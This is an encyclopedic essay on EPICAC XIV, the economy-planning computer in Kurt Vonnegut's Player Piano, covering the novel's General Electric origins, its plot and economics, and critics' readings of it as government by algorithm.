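# EPICAC XIV: the planning computer in Kurt Vonnegut's Player Piano

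## The novel and the origins of its computer

EPICAC XIV is the government computer in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a satirical novel about an America that has automated nearly all of its work. The machine fills a series of chambers in Carlsbad Caverns, New Mexico, and determines what the country makes, what the goods cost and how many people of each ability the economy needs. Vonnegut wrote the novel, his first, after three years as a publicist at General Electric. The entry *Vonnegut, Kurt, Jr* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the novel's subject as the progressive surrender of "production and political decision" to machines.

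### The plot

The story opens ten years after the United States won a war. While the workers were away fighting, managers and engineers learned to run the factories almost without them. Riots broke out after the war, and the authorities jailed thousands of people under antisabotage laws. In Ilium, a factory city in upstate New York, the managers, engineers and civil servants now live in the northwest, the machines occupy the northeast, and almost everybody else lives across the Iroquois River in Homestead. Paul Proteus, the thirty-five-year-old manager of the Ilium Works, has the highest income in the city but cannot quite say what is wrong with him. His old friend Ed Finnerty gives up an important post in Washington, and Paul buys a run-down farm that disgusts his ambitious wife, Anita. Paul's superiors order him to infiltrate an underground group, the Ghost Shirt Society, but the group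 makes him its figurehead. Its revolt against the machines fails.

A second plot follows the Shah of Bratpuhr, the spiritual leader of six million people, on an official tour of the country guided by Ewing J. Halyard, a State Department diplomat. The Shah asks who owns the slaves he keeps seeing. Halyard explains that they are citizens with full rights, and that any man who cannot support himself by doing a job better than a machine goes into the Army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a public labour force whose members call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks". The Shah's interpreter struggles to translate this because their language has words only for the Elite and for the *Takaru*, or slaves, and the Shah concludes that "citizen" means *Takaru*. The two plots cross briefly early on, when the Shah's limousine waits at the Ilium bridge to let Paul's old Plymouth through.

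### General Electric and the milling machine

Vonnegut had studied biochemistry and some engineering and had worked as a reporter in Chicago, a good background for explaining a company's science. According to GE's *Kurt's Cradle* (2016), an article on the company's website, the firm hired him in 1947 on the recommendation of his brother Bernard. His job was to visit the scientists at Schenectady, New York, ask about their work and turn the answers into good news stories. He left in 1950. When he submitted a first draft of *Player Piano*, he asked his editor not to promote it as a satire on one of the world's largest corporations because he feared this would hurt Bernard's career.

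Vonnegut gave the fullest account of the idea's origin in an interview with Standish, a staff writer at *Playboy*. Scans of the magazine's pages, posted as *Kurt Vonnegut, Jr. Playboy interview July 1973* (2012), confirm that it ran in the July 1973 issue. Vonnegut said that in 1949 he saw a computer-operated milling machine, a machine tool that shapes metal with a rotating cutter, making rotors for jet engines and gas turbines. The rotors had a sculptural shape that was expensive for a machinist to cut by hand. The men working on the machine foresaw all sorts of equipment run by "little boxes and punched cards", and Vonnegut wrote the novel in response. The idea made "perfect sense" to him, and he saw nothing vicious in handing every decision to a little box, but he regretted the effect on people "who got their dignity from their jobs." He was referring to a machinist's decisions about how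 to cut metal. He did not mention EPICAC, and it was in the fiction that he went from a box that runs a milling machine to a computer that runs an economy. He also admitted that he had "cheerfully ripped off" the plot of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which he thought had done the same to Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*.

In a later interview, quoted by the critic Donald Morse in *Sensational Implications*, Vonnegut recalled that milling machine operators were among the best-paid machinists in the world, and that the new machine did the job as well as most of them could. The anthropologist David Price, in Portside's *Kurt Vonnegut Warned Us About the Dangers of Automation*, reports that General Electric showed Vonnegut a prototype privately and told him to keep quiet about it, since the union might frighten its members with the prospect of dismissal. Some managers and engineers confided their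 misgivings to him, though none protested in public. Vonnegut later said that their unease, which sounds much like Paul Proteus's, had prompted the book.

The novel was therefore less about the future than its early readers supposed. Vonnegut told The Christian Century that it was about Schenectady and seemed a fantasy only to critics who had never seen the place. The publishing trade, like those critics, treated it as fantasy. According to Morse, Scribner's sold fewer than a third of the first 7,600 copies. The book reached a large public in 1954, when Bantam issued more than 248,000 paperbacks under the title *Utopia-14*.

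### Rudy Hertz's tape

The most important machine in the first chapter is lathe group three, which is controlled by a loop of magnetic tape in a locked steel box rather than by punched cards. Paul walks through Building 58 of the Ilium Works to look at the group, fifty lathes that cut motor shafts in unison and have begun to turn out rejects. About thirteen years earlier, Paul, Finnerty and a third young engineer had asked a foreman for his best machinist, Rudy Hertz, connected recording equipment to his lathe's controls, and taped his movements as he turned one shaft. Hertz did not really understand the equipment, but he was pleased that the engineers had chosen him out of thousands, and they took him across the street for a beer afterwards. By feeding the taped signals to more lathes, Paul can now make "the essence of Rudy Hertz" produce one shaft or a thousand.

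Vonnegut specifies that that essence is Rudy switching on the power, setting the speeds and controlling the cutting tool. Nothing else about him was useful to the lathe or the economy. The tape does not record his devotion to a collie or his belief that a nightly Bible verse could save the world.

General Electric had built this device. In *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble describes a system called record-playback, which the Schenectady engineers Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated in 1947. A machinist operated a machine tool while magnetic tape recorded its motions, and on playback the machine repeated them to within a thousandth of an inch. In the demonstrations the engineers did the cutting themselves, although the company employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world. "We didn't go tell the union about the project," Holmes recalled, which fits Price's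 story of the hushed-up prototype.

Noble states without qualification that record-playback inspired the novel. The tape in Building 58 supports this, but Vonnegut himself spoke of computers and punched cards, which suggest a rival technology, numerical control. In numerical control, a programmer works out every movement of the tool from the drawing and writes it down as coded instructions, without a machinist performing the job first. General Electric was turning from record-playback to numerical control around 1949. Vonnegut may have seen both, or he may have conflated them when he recalled them twenty-four years later.

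The difference affects how much the novel's warning proves. Each recording makes only one part, so whenever the design changes, somebody has to machine a new original. A factory that uses recordings therefore still needs machinists like Rudy Hertz, and their union keeps some control over production. Noble argues that this is why managers dropped record-playback in favour of numerical control, and he faults Vonnegut for blurring the two. The criticism is fair, because Vonnegut's lathes have cut the same shaft for thirteen years, and few real machine shops work like that. Noble also notes that the engineers gave little thought to what would happen when tools wore down or materials varied and nobody was at the machine to adjust for it. Vonnegut anticipated this problem in the novel, where lathe group three is losing accuracy, a red light comes on in the office of Paul's secretary, and Paul can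 only accept the rejects until the machines break down.

In an interview carried by WMRA (2023), the roboticist Robin Murphy described the method as a robot learning by demonstration, and Rudy as a man proud of having lost his job that way. The description of Rudy is slightly inaccurate. He was close to retirement when the engineers recorded him, and when Paul meets him again in a Homestead saloon, he is senile and remembers only his prime. The younger men at the bar are the ones who lost their jobs, and they stare at Paul in silence while Rudy shows him off.

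The saloon scene also gives the book its title. A player piano plays itself from a roll of punched paper, which a pianist can make by performing at a keyboard that records each note. Rudy puts a nickel in the saloon's machine in Paul's honour and points at the moving keys. "You can almost see a ghost sitting there playing his heart out," he shouts. Rudy doesn't realize he is describing himself, but Paul has been in Building 58 that same day, and he pulls free and hurries out to his car.

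### Three industrial revolutions

Between the factory and the saloon, Paul talks briefly with his secretary, Katharine Finch, who has been typing one of his speeches. In it, he says that the First Industrial Revolution "devalued muscle work" and the second devalued routine mental work. They both take routine mental work to mean what a factory hand used to do all day, which Katharine describes as using the senses, then a reflex, then the senses again. Rudy's tape and the electric eyes that inspect each weld in Building 58 belong to this second stage. Paul reflects that hardly any of the equipment would have been new to Thomas Edison, who died in 1931, and that only the combination was new.

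Katharine asks whether there will be a third revolution. Paul guesses that it has been going on for some time, if she means thinking machines, and says that big computers like EPICAC already devalue human thinking "in specialized fields". She sums up the sequence as "First the muscle work, then the routine work, then, maybe, the real brainwork." Paul hopes he will not live to see that last step. Morse summarises the scheme as a world about to enter a third revolution in which machines will do all the thinking, but in Paul's account the change has already begun and is only partial so far.

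Paul credits the first two stages to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who, he says, "said all that way back in the nineteen-forties." The real Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The date fits his *Cybernetics* (1948), but Morse cites another scholar, David Hughes, who thinks that Vonnegut worked from the popular version, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener's forecast was blunter than Paul's. He predicted that a person of mediocre attainments or less would have nothing to sell that was worth anyone's money to buy. Halyard's rule about who must join the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps reads like that prediction turned into policy. Vonnegut was still thinking about Wiener in 1973, when he mentioned to Standish that Wiener had refused to give any more information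 to industry or the government.

### The first EPICAC

Vonnegut had already used the computer's name in "EPICAC", a comic short story published in the magazine *Collier's* in November 1950. The machine in the story covers about an acre of a college physics building, weighs seven tons and has cost the taxpayer $776,434,927.54. The military wants it to plot rocket courses and work out supplies for an amphibious landing "right down to the last cigar and hand grenade". It does this work sluggishly. One night the narrator, a mathematician whose colleague Pat will not marry him, leaves the dials in a jumble and types in a question, using numbers for letters. The machine prints a sensible reply. He explains love and poetry to it using a dictionary, and it writes a 280-line poem, which the narrator signs and gives to Pat.

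The computer then wants to marry her itself. The narrator types that machines exist to serve men, and it asks whether men are smarter. When he says yes, it asks him to multiply 7,887,007 by 4,345,985,879, then prints the correct seventeen-digit answer while he sits sweating. He gets out of the argument by telling it that women cannot love machines and that this is fate. Vonnegut has mentioned earlier that the computer will destroy itself over a problem with no solution, and by morning it has burned out. It has left a message on the paper ribbon saying that it does not want to be a machine or to think about war, along with enough anniversary poems for 500 years.

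The name echoes ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania showed to the public in February 1946. Morse identifies ENIAC as the model for the novel's machine and says it weighed thirty tons and had eighteen thousand vacuum tubes. The story's EPICAC, supposedly the biggest computer in the world, weighs less than a quarter as much as ENIAC. Several critics have also heard a pun on ipecac, a medicine that makes people vomit. Vonnegut very likely noticed the pun, though Morse cites no statement from him about it.

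The novel keeps the computer's name and military past from the 1950 story but drops its personality. The first EPICAC in the novel planned the coming war, down to the cigarettes and chocolate bars needed for air force morale, and EPICAC XIV grew out of that machine through successive extensions. When Halyard takes the Shah to the caverns for the dedication ceremony, the Shah kneels before a glowing bank of tubes and chants an ancient riddle, which his people believe an all-wise god will one day answer. The computer hums and clicks as before. The President explains that you have to punch the questions in and that the answers come out on tape, which is also how the story's narrator talked to his friend EPICAC. Then the President looks doubtful and asks the chief engineer whether you can just talk to it, and the engineer tells him you can't.

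## How EPICAC XIV plans production and prices

### One order for refrigerators

On the day the novel opens, Paul Proteus looks into the control box for a group of twelve welding machines in Building 58 and sees that they have three more days of refrigerator backs to make. Mechanical hands push two steel plates under the welding heads, electric eyes inspect the join, and the plates slide down a chute to the punch presses in the basement. Each machine does this every seventeen seconds, so together they weld about 2,500 pairs of plates an hour.

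After three days the machines will switch themselves off until the next order arrives. The order starts with EPICAC, which calculates how many refrigerator backs the economy can absorb. Headquarters sends the order to Paul, who passes it to his deputy, Lawson Shepherd. Shepherd is responsible for Buildings 53 to 71 and sets the controls. The welding continues that day although Shepherd has called in sick. Paul suspects that he is really out looking for a transfer.

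Paul and Shepherd both have doctorates, but they only pass the number on. They have some say over other things. When headquarters wanted to tear down the oldest part of Building 58, Paul saved it by claiming that it would interest visitors. He has had less success with his requests to scrap lathe group three. People at headquarters will at least listen to an argument about a building or a lathe, but nobody in the chapter argues about how many refrigerators to make.

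### What the computer decides

The fullest list of the computer's powers comes in Chapter XI, where the President dedicates EPICAC XIV in Carlsbad Caverns. The machine, which is already running, sets the quantity and price of everything that "America and her customers" can have, from refrigerators and turbine-generators to door knobs, rubber heels and pinochle decks. It calculates how many engineers, managers, researchers and civil servants the country will need in the coming years to deliver these goods, and with what skills. It sets the IQ and aptitude levels that separate "the useful men from the useless ones". It also calculates how many soldiers and Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps members the country can support, where, and at what pay. Separate personnel machines match individual people to jobs.

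Morse says the computer also decides what kinds of books people should read and which degrees universities may offer. Neither power is on the list in Chapter XI.

The figures EPICAC XIV sets depend on one another. The Corps's pay limits what its members can spend, and prices determine how far the money goes, so the number of refrigerators the economy can absorb depends partly on other figures that EPICAC XIV has set. EPICAC XIV therefore controls much of the demand it is estimating, while an ordinary manufacturer has to guess at demand and finds out it guessed wrong when refrigerators go unsold.

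The line between useful and useless people similarly depends on how many people the plan requires. If next year's plan required fewer engineers, an engineer who was useful this year could become useless without having changed.

### From war plans to door knobs

EPICAC I, the original war planner, is still in the caverns when Halyard shows them to the Shah, but it is now little more than an appendix or tonsil of EPICAC XIV. As the war approached, its performance convinced people that it should plan in their place. It could consider far more factors than a general staff. When it compared high-explosive bombs with atomic weapons for supporting troops, it took account of the supply of explosives and fissionable material, the spacing of enemy foxholes, the labour situation in each industry and the number of planes that anti-aircraft fire would probably bring down. Vonnegut remarks that EPICAC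 I gave some validity to "all things considered", a phrase generals had always liked to use when asking Congress for money.

During and after the war, the country kept buying intelligence "by the foot and pound and kilowatt". EPICAC XIV now fills thirty-one chambers, and the Army major on duty values the property in his care at nine billion dollars. Halyard, on his thirty-seventh visit, knows by heart that the smallest chamber contains enough wire to reach the moon four times and that the machine has more vacuum tubes than the State of New York had before World War II. The Shah replies that people in his land "sleep with smart women and make good brains cheap."

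The computer's excellent guidance during the war depended on its being "given the facts by human beings", such as a count of the foxholes. People must also supply the figures for the peacetime plan, but the chapter does not say who collects or checks them.

A wartime planner also has a clear aim, winning, while the purpose of a peacetime economy is much less obvious. The chapter moves from wartime to peacetime planning in a sentence about extending the computer through the caverns, and no character asks whether a machine that was good at the first should be given the second.

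### Private industry without competition

When Halyard explains the economy to the Shah in Chapter II, the Shah calls it "Communism". Halyard vehemently denies this. He says that private companies own and manage industry, and that a committee of industry leaders, "not politicians", coordinates them to prevent the waste of competition. The government taxes the part of industry's income that once went to labour, and uses this money and personal income taxes to pay the soldiers and the Corps, who spend it on more products. A factory that replaces its machinists with tapes saves their wages but owes tax on its machines, and the machinists get some of the money back as government pay.

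The tax addresses an obvious problem, since a country that automated its factories and left the workers penniless would soon run short of customers. Even so, the Americans in the novel do not seem able to buy everything their factories make. The foreign dignitaries whom Halyard escorts through the caverns all represent people who are "untapped markets" for American goods. The Shah, however, thinks he has come to learn something for the good of his people.

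Morse calls the system "private socialism", in which the government regulates corporations that no longer need to compete because they are monopolies. The name fits, but the part about regulation is doubtful, because by Halyard's account the industry leaders do the coordinating themselves. Their committee is the National Industrial, Commercial, Communications, Foodstuffs, and Resources Board, or the national board. Finnerty gives up a Washington post on the National Industrial Planning Board, which is apparently the same body or a branch of it. Halyard thinks the national board and EPICAC XIV do all the planning between them, but it is unclear which would prevail in a disagreement.

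### The case for the system

Vonnegut includes a strong argument for this system. Paul remembers what factories were like when people ran the machines. Workers' hangovers, debts, family squabbles and grudges against the boss affected the product, and so did their happiness. Every year the number of rejects began to rise around December 5, became very high after Christmas and even higher after New Year, and returned to normal in mid-January. Companies had to allow for this in their prices. Paul thinks lathe group three belongs in a museum, but he would bet that it wastes only a tenth of what it did under human control.

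Halyard says that less error and less competition have raised the average man's standard of living "immensely", and nothing in these chapters contradicts him. Paul goes further, telling himself that the world is now free of mass starvation, mass imprisonment, mass torture and mass murder. The claim about imprisonment is hard to reconcile with the thousands of people jailed after the riots, but if even half of the list is true, it is a large benefit to weigh against the boredom of Homestead.

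Halyard defends computer planning as fair as well as skilled. He tells the Shah that EPICAC XIV can consider hundreds or thousands of sides of a question at once, "utterly fairly", without emotion and without forgetting anything. A human planner might favor a brother-in-law in the refrigerator business. Halyard is too diplomatic to answer the Shah's joke about cheap brains aloud, but he reflects that people have tried that method about a trillion times without producing a brain that reliably did the right thing even once in a hundred chances.

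Halyard concludes that EPICAC XIV is "dead right about everything", but his reasons don't support so strong a claim. A computer that considers a thousand things fairly can still start from a wrong figure, and it also needs a weight for each one. If a new machine would make refrigerators slightly cheaper but put four hundred people out of work, a perfect memory and a lack of emotion can't determine how much cheaper the refrigerators have to be to justify the change. Somebody has to decide that, or the designers will build in an answer without noticing.

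### President Lynn reads a speech

The person left to make such decisions is President Jonathan Lynn, who speaks at the dedication ceremony. Lynn, whose original name was Alfred Planck, went straight from a three-hour television programme to the White House. He is tall, boyish and charming, and he did not finish high school. He reads a speech that somebody else wrote, pronouncing "chaos" as "koze". According to the speech, EPICAC XIV is the greatest individual in history, and the wisest man who ever lived was a worm by comparison.

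Halyard grows angrier and wonders what President Lynn, who earns three times his salary, actually does. The national board and EPICAC XIV do the planning, the personnel machines fill the important government jobs with capable civil servants, and Lynn reads whatever people hand him. Halyard thinks that politics and government have separated, as religion and government did centuries earlier, and that the two now exist side by side but touch "almost nowhere". The novel hints at this as early as its second page, where the presidency is the only job close in importance to running the nation's industry.

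The separation doesn't bother Halyard, but he is horrified by the thought of the old days, when any American boy might grow up to be President and then had to run the country. It is hard to disagree with him while Lynn is speaking, so the scene works partly as an argument for EPICAC XIV. But voters have little reason to look for a thinker when they are choosing somebody to read speeches, so Lynn may be a product of the system as well as an excuse for it. Americans still vote, but the President they elect has no say in how many engineers the country will need or what a soldier earns.

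The Shah takes the speech more seriously than anyone else does. He thinks a being that makes the wisest of men look like a worm might be the god his people are waiting for, who will end suffering on earth, so he tests it with their riddle. In his interpreter Khashdrahr's translation, the riddle is four lines about silver bells, maidens, sinking lakes and tigers' teeth, and it does not contain a question. The Shah listens to the computer's hum and says "Nibo", which means "nothing". Lynn then tries the riddle and gives up, which does not surprise Khashdrahr. On the way out, the Shah curls his lip at the equipment and calls it a false god, using the word "Baku", the name of the mud and straw figures that a small infidel tribe makes.

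Khashdrahr says that EPICAC could not answer the riddle, but this proves little about the computer's ability because nobody had punched the riddle in. The scene does more damage to Lynn's speech, which called EPICAC the greatest individual in history. The computer only responds to questions in the right format, and it will not raise one that nobody has thought to ask, such as whether the country would be better off with fewer refrigerators and more machinists.

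Vonnegut does not entirely side with the Shah either. When Halyard asks how the infidel tribe is getting on, Khashdrahr replies that they all died of cholera last spring, and adds, "Of course." He seems to think this is what happens to people who worship mud. The kingdom let a whole tribe die and drew a religious lesson from it, which weakens the case for doing without planners.

### Who chooses the goals?

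The national board presumably chooses the economy's goals, since neither the President nor the voters do and EPICAC XIV calculates only quantities. The board's members come from the industries whose output they plan, and the goals Halyard describes are ones such people would probably choose: more goods, less waste and no competition.

Customers arguably choose how many door knobs are made, because EPICAC XIV estimates what people will buy and the factories make it. But their purchases give them no say over the aptitude levels that class some people as useless, and the people of Homestead can't show that they want interesting work by shopping.

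In December 1948, nearly four years before the novel appeared, the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle described a computer with some of the same powers. He was reviewing Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* for *Le Monde*, under a headline about the coming "governing machine". *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the article. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information, such as data on production and the market, and work out how events would probably develop, given average human psychology and the measures the authorities could take. A larger version might cover every political decision. It would make the state the best-informed player in every game, and everyone else would have to choose between cooperating with the plan and almost immediate ruin, without the state needing to use violence.

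Dubarle saw a serious obstacle in the way people react to each result, which changes the rules of the game and makes prediction unstable. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American presidential election. He thought the game could be stable only if most players were either ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit or willing to leave the decisions to a privileged few. The voters who sent Lynn to the White House to be "suitably awed" on their behalf come close to meeting both conditions.

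Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no computers existed when Dubarle wrote this. Triclot argues that Dubarle was imagining a punched-card office on an enormous scale, which would also describe EPICAC XIV. By September 1950 Dubarle was much calmer, and he told readers of the magazine *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

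In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, which fairly describes how the refrigerator order reaches Shepherd. In the revised edition of 1954, he quotes Dubarle's article at length and replies to it. His translation makes the machine sound more passive than the French does. Dubarle writes about the measures that one can take at a given moment, which Wiener translates as quantities that one can measure. The French word allows either meaning, but Triclot takes Dubarle to mean the effects of policies, and a machine that compares policies is much closer to EPICAC XIV than one that only forecasts.

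In his reply, Wiener says that the governing machine is far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The danger he sees is that "a human being or a block of human beings" will use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also do without the machine and adopt methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. EPICAC XIV is much more sophisticated than any machine Wiener had seen, but it shows no sign of trying to rule, and his warning applies better to the national board than to the computer. Wiener also says that people should not trust a machine's decisions until they have examined the principles on which it works and made sure that they accept them. Halyard, who has been to the caverns thirty-seven times, can recite the length of the wire but does not explain those principles to the Shah.

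Wiener also complains that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he means the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example is a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested in the mechanism and hardly at all in the music.

The resemblance to Vonnegut is striking, since the line "Democracy owed its life to know-how" appears on the first page of *Player Piano*. David Hughes, whom Morse cites, believes that Vonnegut was indebted to the 1950 edition of Wiener's book, from which he could have taken the phrase, the piano and perhaps the governing machine. But the wording of these passages comes from the 1954 edition, published two years after the novel, so it cannot show what Vonnegut had read by 1952. Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint, says that Wiener reorganised the book for the 1954 edition and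 toned down some of its comments, but left several chapters essentially unchanged. Vonnegut could also have found the word "know-how" elsewhere, since Wiener complains that the newspapers had been full of it since the atomic bomb.

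## How readers have linked the novel to government by algorithm

Most people who write about *Player Piano* write about lost jobs. Some also discuss the tests that sort people, and a few discuss EPICAC XIV, but they rarely link the novel explicitly to algorithmic governance, the use of computer procedures to make or shape decisions that bind the public. The readers who come closest disagree about who holds power in the novel, a question the first reviewers already raised.

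### The first reviews

Granville Hicks reviewed the novel in *The New York Times* on August 17, 1952, the day before publication, and compared it to Ignatius Donnelly's *Caesar's Column* and Jack London's *The Iron Heel*. In both of those books, a tiny oligarchy rules America and a revolt against it fails. Hicks thought Vonnegut's oligarchs were engineers instead of capitalists. Machines had replaced office workers as well as labourers, so only the few people who designed and controlled the machines had anything left to do. Hicks mentions no computer in the text reprinted in Book Marks' *A 1952 Review of Kurt Vonnegut's First Novel*.

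Hicks's talk of oligarchy suits the national board better than it suits Paul Proteus, though. Paul only passes on orders, and EPICAC XIV sets even the number of engineers. Hicks was right that the satire had a contemporary target. He pointed out that the machines in the book already existed and that companies already kept up morale much as Vonnegut's engineers do, by methods that William H. Whyte had just described in *Is Anybody Listening?* Hicks would not say whether Vonnegut was "a trustworthy prophet".

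The Kirkus reviewer enjoyed the novel's "absurdly ingenious machines", including an automatic checkers player, a talking helicopter and a monstrous machine with "a tape recorder memory". This last machine could be EPICAC XIV, or the reviewer may have misremembered lathe group three. The reviewer treated it as a marvel and did not describe it as governing people.

### Norbert Wiener's letter

Scribner's also sent a copy to Norbert Wiener, whom Paul credits by name. The New Republic's *Kurt Vonnegut’s Electric Literature*, a review of Ginger Strand's biography of the Vonnegut brothers, calls Wiener "an idol of Kurt's". *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, an excerpt from that biography, traces one of Vonnegut's early stories to Wiener's refusal to help the military. In January 1947 Wiener had cancelled a talk at a symposium on high-speed calculating machines because the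 military was paying for it.

Wiener did not return the admiration. In *N. Wiener et W. Norbert*, Cassou-Noguès (2013) quotes the letter that Wiener sent to Hope English at Scribner's on July 17, 1952. Wiener said of the novel that he had been "reading bits of it from time to time". He classed it as the work of a science fiction specialist, said that he missed Jules Verne and H. G. Wells, and called the newer writers "devotees of a new cult". He thought that somebody had been bound to write this book, and that different authors would probably write it four or five times over "with varying degrees of originality."

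Cassou-Noguès remarks on how critical Wiener's letter is of a novel that refers to him and illustrates several of his themes. He lists Vonnegut among the science fiction writers Wiener corresponded with, but Wiener sent this letter to the publisher. In the part Cassou-Noguès quotes, Wiener, who had read the book in pieces, mostly complains about the genre and does not discuss EPICAC or economic planning.

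Wiener explained the complaint in another letter that November, writing that science fiction convinced the average reader that he was thinking scientifically when he was not. He found more relevant thought about the new age in old folklore, such as the tales of the three wishes and the magician's apprentice. In "The Monkey's Paw", a W. W. Jacobs story that Wiener liked to cite, wishes come true in a horribly literal way. This fairly describes *Player Piano*, where the planners ask for more goods and less waste and get both, but also create Homestead, the district where people displaced by machines live.

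Wiener's view of scientists was also close to Vonnegut's. In October 1953 he told his editor that the age gave scientists just enough half-knowledge to make them "subservient agents for policy formulated by our real heroes, the businessmen". Paul and his deputy are in roughly that position. Wiener also published two stories in 1952 as "W. Norbert", a pseudonym meant to separate his light work from his science without hiding who had written it.

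### Who governs?

Miller's Book Review quotes nearly all of the list of the computer's powers and concludes that "EPICAC runs everything." It then describes a scene that weakens this claim. Checker Charley, a checkers-playing machine, loses to Paul and catches fire because of a loose connection that Finnerty had noticed but kept quiet about. Finnerty says that a machine out to make chumps of men can fix its own connections. The machines need maintenance, so a government that depends on a computer also depends on whoever maintains it. One reader commenting at Miller's Book Review adds that any program's errors are ultimately the fault of the human who wrote it.

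The literary scholar Morse discusses EPICAC XIV at some length and uses the phrase "governing by computer". He argues that such government makes society sterile, and that people accept it because it offers certainty. As evidence of the harm, he points to Paul's marriage, in which Anita picks her husband's clothes to match those of men slightly above him and coaches him on how to behave at meetings.

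The argument about certainty is doubtful. Bud Calhoun, an engineer in Ilium, loses his job to a machine he invented, and nobody in Ilium can be sure next year's plan will include them. EPICAC XIV gives certainty to the planners, who know how many refrigerators the factories will make. The people in the plan get a guaranteed living, which is worth having but leaves them little say in how they spend their days.

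Morse is more convincing on consent. He compares the novel's America with *Walden Two* (1948), in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a happy community shaped by planners. He borrows the critic John Pierce's phrase "the hubris of altruism" for the habit of imposing ideals on people for their own good. Nobody consults the people about the planners' values or asks whether they want to take part. This objection would stand even if EPICAC XIV's plans were always accurate and generous, because the people living under them still would not have agreed to them.

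In The Daily Vonnegut's *Josh Privett- On Player Piano*, Privett asks why the rebels start rebuilding the machines at the end of the novel. He answers that families, schools, advertising and television have made them "thorough believers in mechanization", including those whose lives it has damaged. If he is right, a referendum might not change much, since Homestead could well vote to keep EPICAC XIV.

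Morse also follows the idea into Vonnegut's second novel, *The Sirens of Titan* (1959). The inhabitants of the planet Tralfamadore build machines to free themselves for higher purposes, but they never find a purpose high enough. They finally ask the machines to work out what their highest purpose is. The machines report that they don't have one, and the Tralfamadorians make the mistake of accepting that answer. In *Player Piano*, the Shah wants to ask EPICAC XIV a similar question about what people are for.

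Morse never quite settles who is in charge in *Player Piano*. He describes a society run by machines and also "a planned society run by corporations for profit". People could address rule by machines by taking decisions away from the computer, but if the corporations are the problem, a human committee drawn from the same industries could replace EPICAC XIV and leave Homestead much as it was.

In *The Price of Mechanization*, an essay for an engineers' magazine on technology and society, Moore (2019) firmly favours the corporate reading. For Moore, the real issue is that automation can "conveniently mask a consolidation of power", with a few organisations deciding who gets to take part in society. Moore thinks this makes the novel a better guide to the present than *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or *Brave New World*. In Moore's view, no single Big Brother controls all thought, but the novel's imperfect,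 corporate kind of oppression applies "with few facts changed". The largest change would be to the national production plan.

Moore also writes that one central computer assigns jobs, education and social position. This merges EPICAC XIV with the personnel machines, although Moore's example helps to separate them. A man cannot find a new post because the Ilium Works already has "its one allotted lubrication engineer", and the machines will not allow a second. The allotment is the kind of planning decision EPICAC XIV makes, and the personnel machines apply it. Even if he were an excellent lubrication engineer, he could not appeal, because the machine that rejects him did not set the number of posts.

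A short libertarian review comes closest to treating the novel as a book about economic planning. In the July 2005 review, Thomas Sipos warned that readers who look only at technology and lost jobs may miss the novel's satire of modern America. He called the system a "corporate command economy" combined with "cradle-to-grave socialism". The Shah says more or less the same thing to Halyard in one word. However, Sipos discusses computers as competitors for the engineers' jobs, and his target is the oligarchy that commands the economy.

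### Tests, cards and recommendations

Recent comment has dealt more with the novel's sorting of people than with its production plan. *“Player Piano” (Revisited) in the Age of AI* (2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, discusses the growing power of a technological elite. The post does not name EPICAC. It describes the novel's America as a country where engineers direct the economy, politicians are figureheads, and a single classification test, taken in adolescence and judged by machine, decides who may become an engineer.

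The post simplifies the system. In the novel a machine also draws an Achievement and Aptitude Profile, a graph of abilities, for each college graduate, so testing continues well after adolescence. Not everyone respects the results, either. One manager assures a colleague's low-scoring son that the blood in his veins will be more than enough for the job. Compared with a meritocracy, the system is harsher on people in Homestead and more lenient with the managers' children.

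David Price's essay for Portside connects the novel's standardised tests and its recordings of workers' movements with modern AI, which he thinks is ready to replace people from fast-food workers to programmers. On the website Robotics Through Science Fiction, the roboticist Robin Murphy credits Vonnegut with predicting automated medical diagnosis and recommender systems, which use data about people to suggest things to them. The novel's personnel machines also match people to options, using punched cards that hold each person's test results and job code, but the lubrication engineer cannot ignore his rejection the way a customer can ignore a suggested film. Murphy takes the book's main theme to be vanity, in that people tell themselves the "comforting lie" that intelligence and creativity make them irreplaceable.

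These readings do not include a detailed comparison with software that screens job applicants or decides welfare claims. The novel's personnel machines also judge people by a stored record, but critics have mostly not discussed the similarity.

### Did Vonnegut misjudge the economy?

Some readers think the novel rests on an economic mistake, a charge that the economist Paul Krugman partly withdrew in *Technology's Revenge* (1994). For twenty years, he wrote, it seemed that Vonnegut "could not have been more wrong", because rich countries were creating the well-paid jobs for average workers that Vonnegut had expected automation to destroy. Over the next two decades, the real wages of young American men without college degrees fell by 20 percent or more, although the average worker produced about 25 percent more in 1993 than in 1973. In 1979 a young man with a degree and five years' experience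 earned 30 percent more than a similar man with only a high school education, and by 1989 the gap was 74 percent. Krugman blamed technology that favoured skilled workers, but admitted that economists did not know quite how it did so.

He did not expect this to last. Computers were already good at formal reasoning and poor at common sense, so he speculated that software might one day replace most tax lawyers while gardeners and house cleaners still earned good money. He asked who cleaned Vonnegut's automated factories, and claimed that the novel doesn't describe how machines could do such work. But in the novel a mechanical sweeper terrifies the cat that Paul brings into the Ilium Works to catch mice, as Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019) recalls.

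Krugman speculated that machines might master the work of clever people first. He does not discuss EPICAC XIV, but if he is right, the computer's IQ and aptitude levels could select the wrong group. Paul and Katharine expected machines to take over brainwork last. Miller's Book Review observes that AI is now automating more and more intellectual labour, which suggests that Krugman's guess about the order was better.

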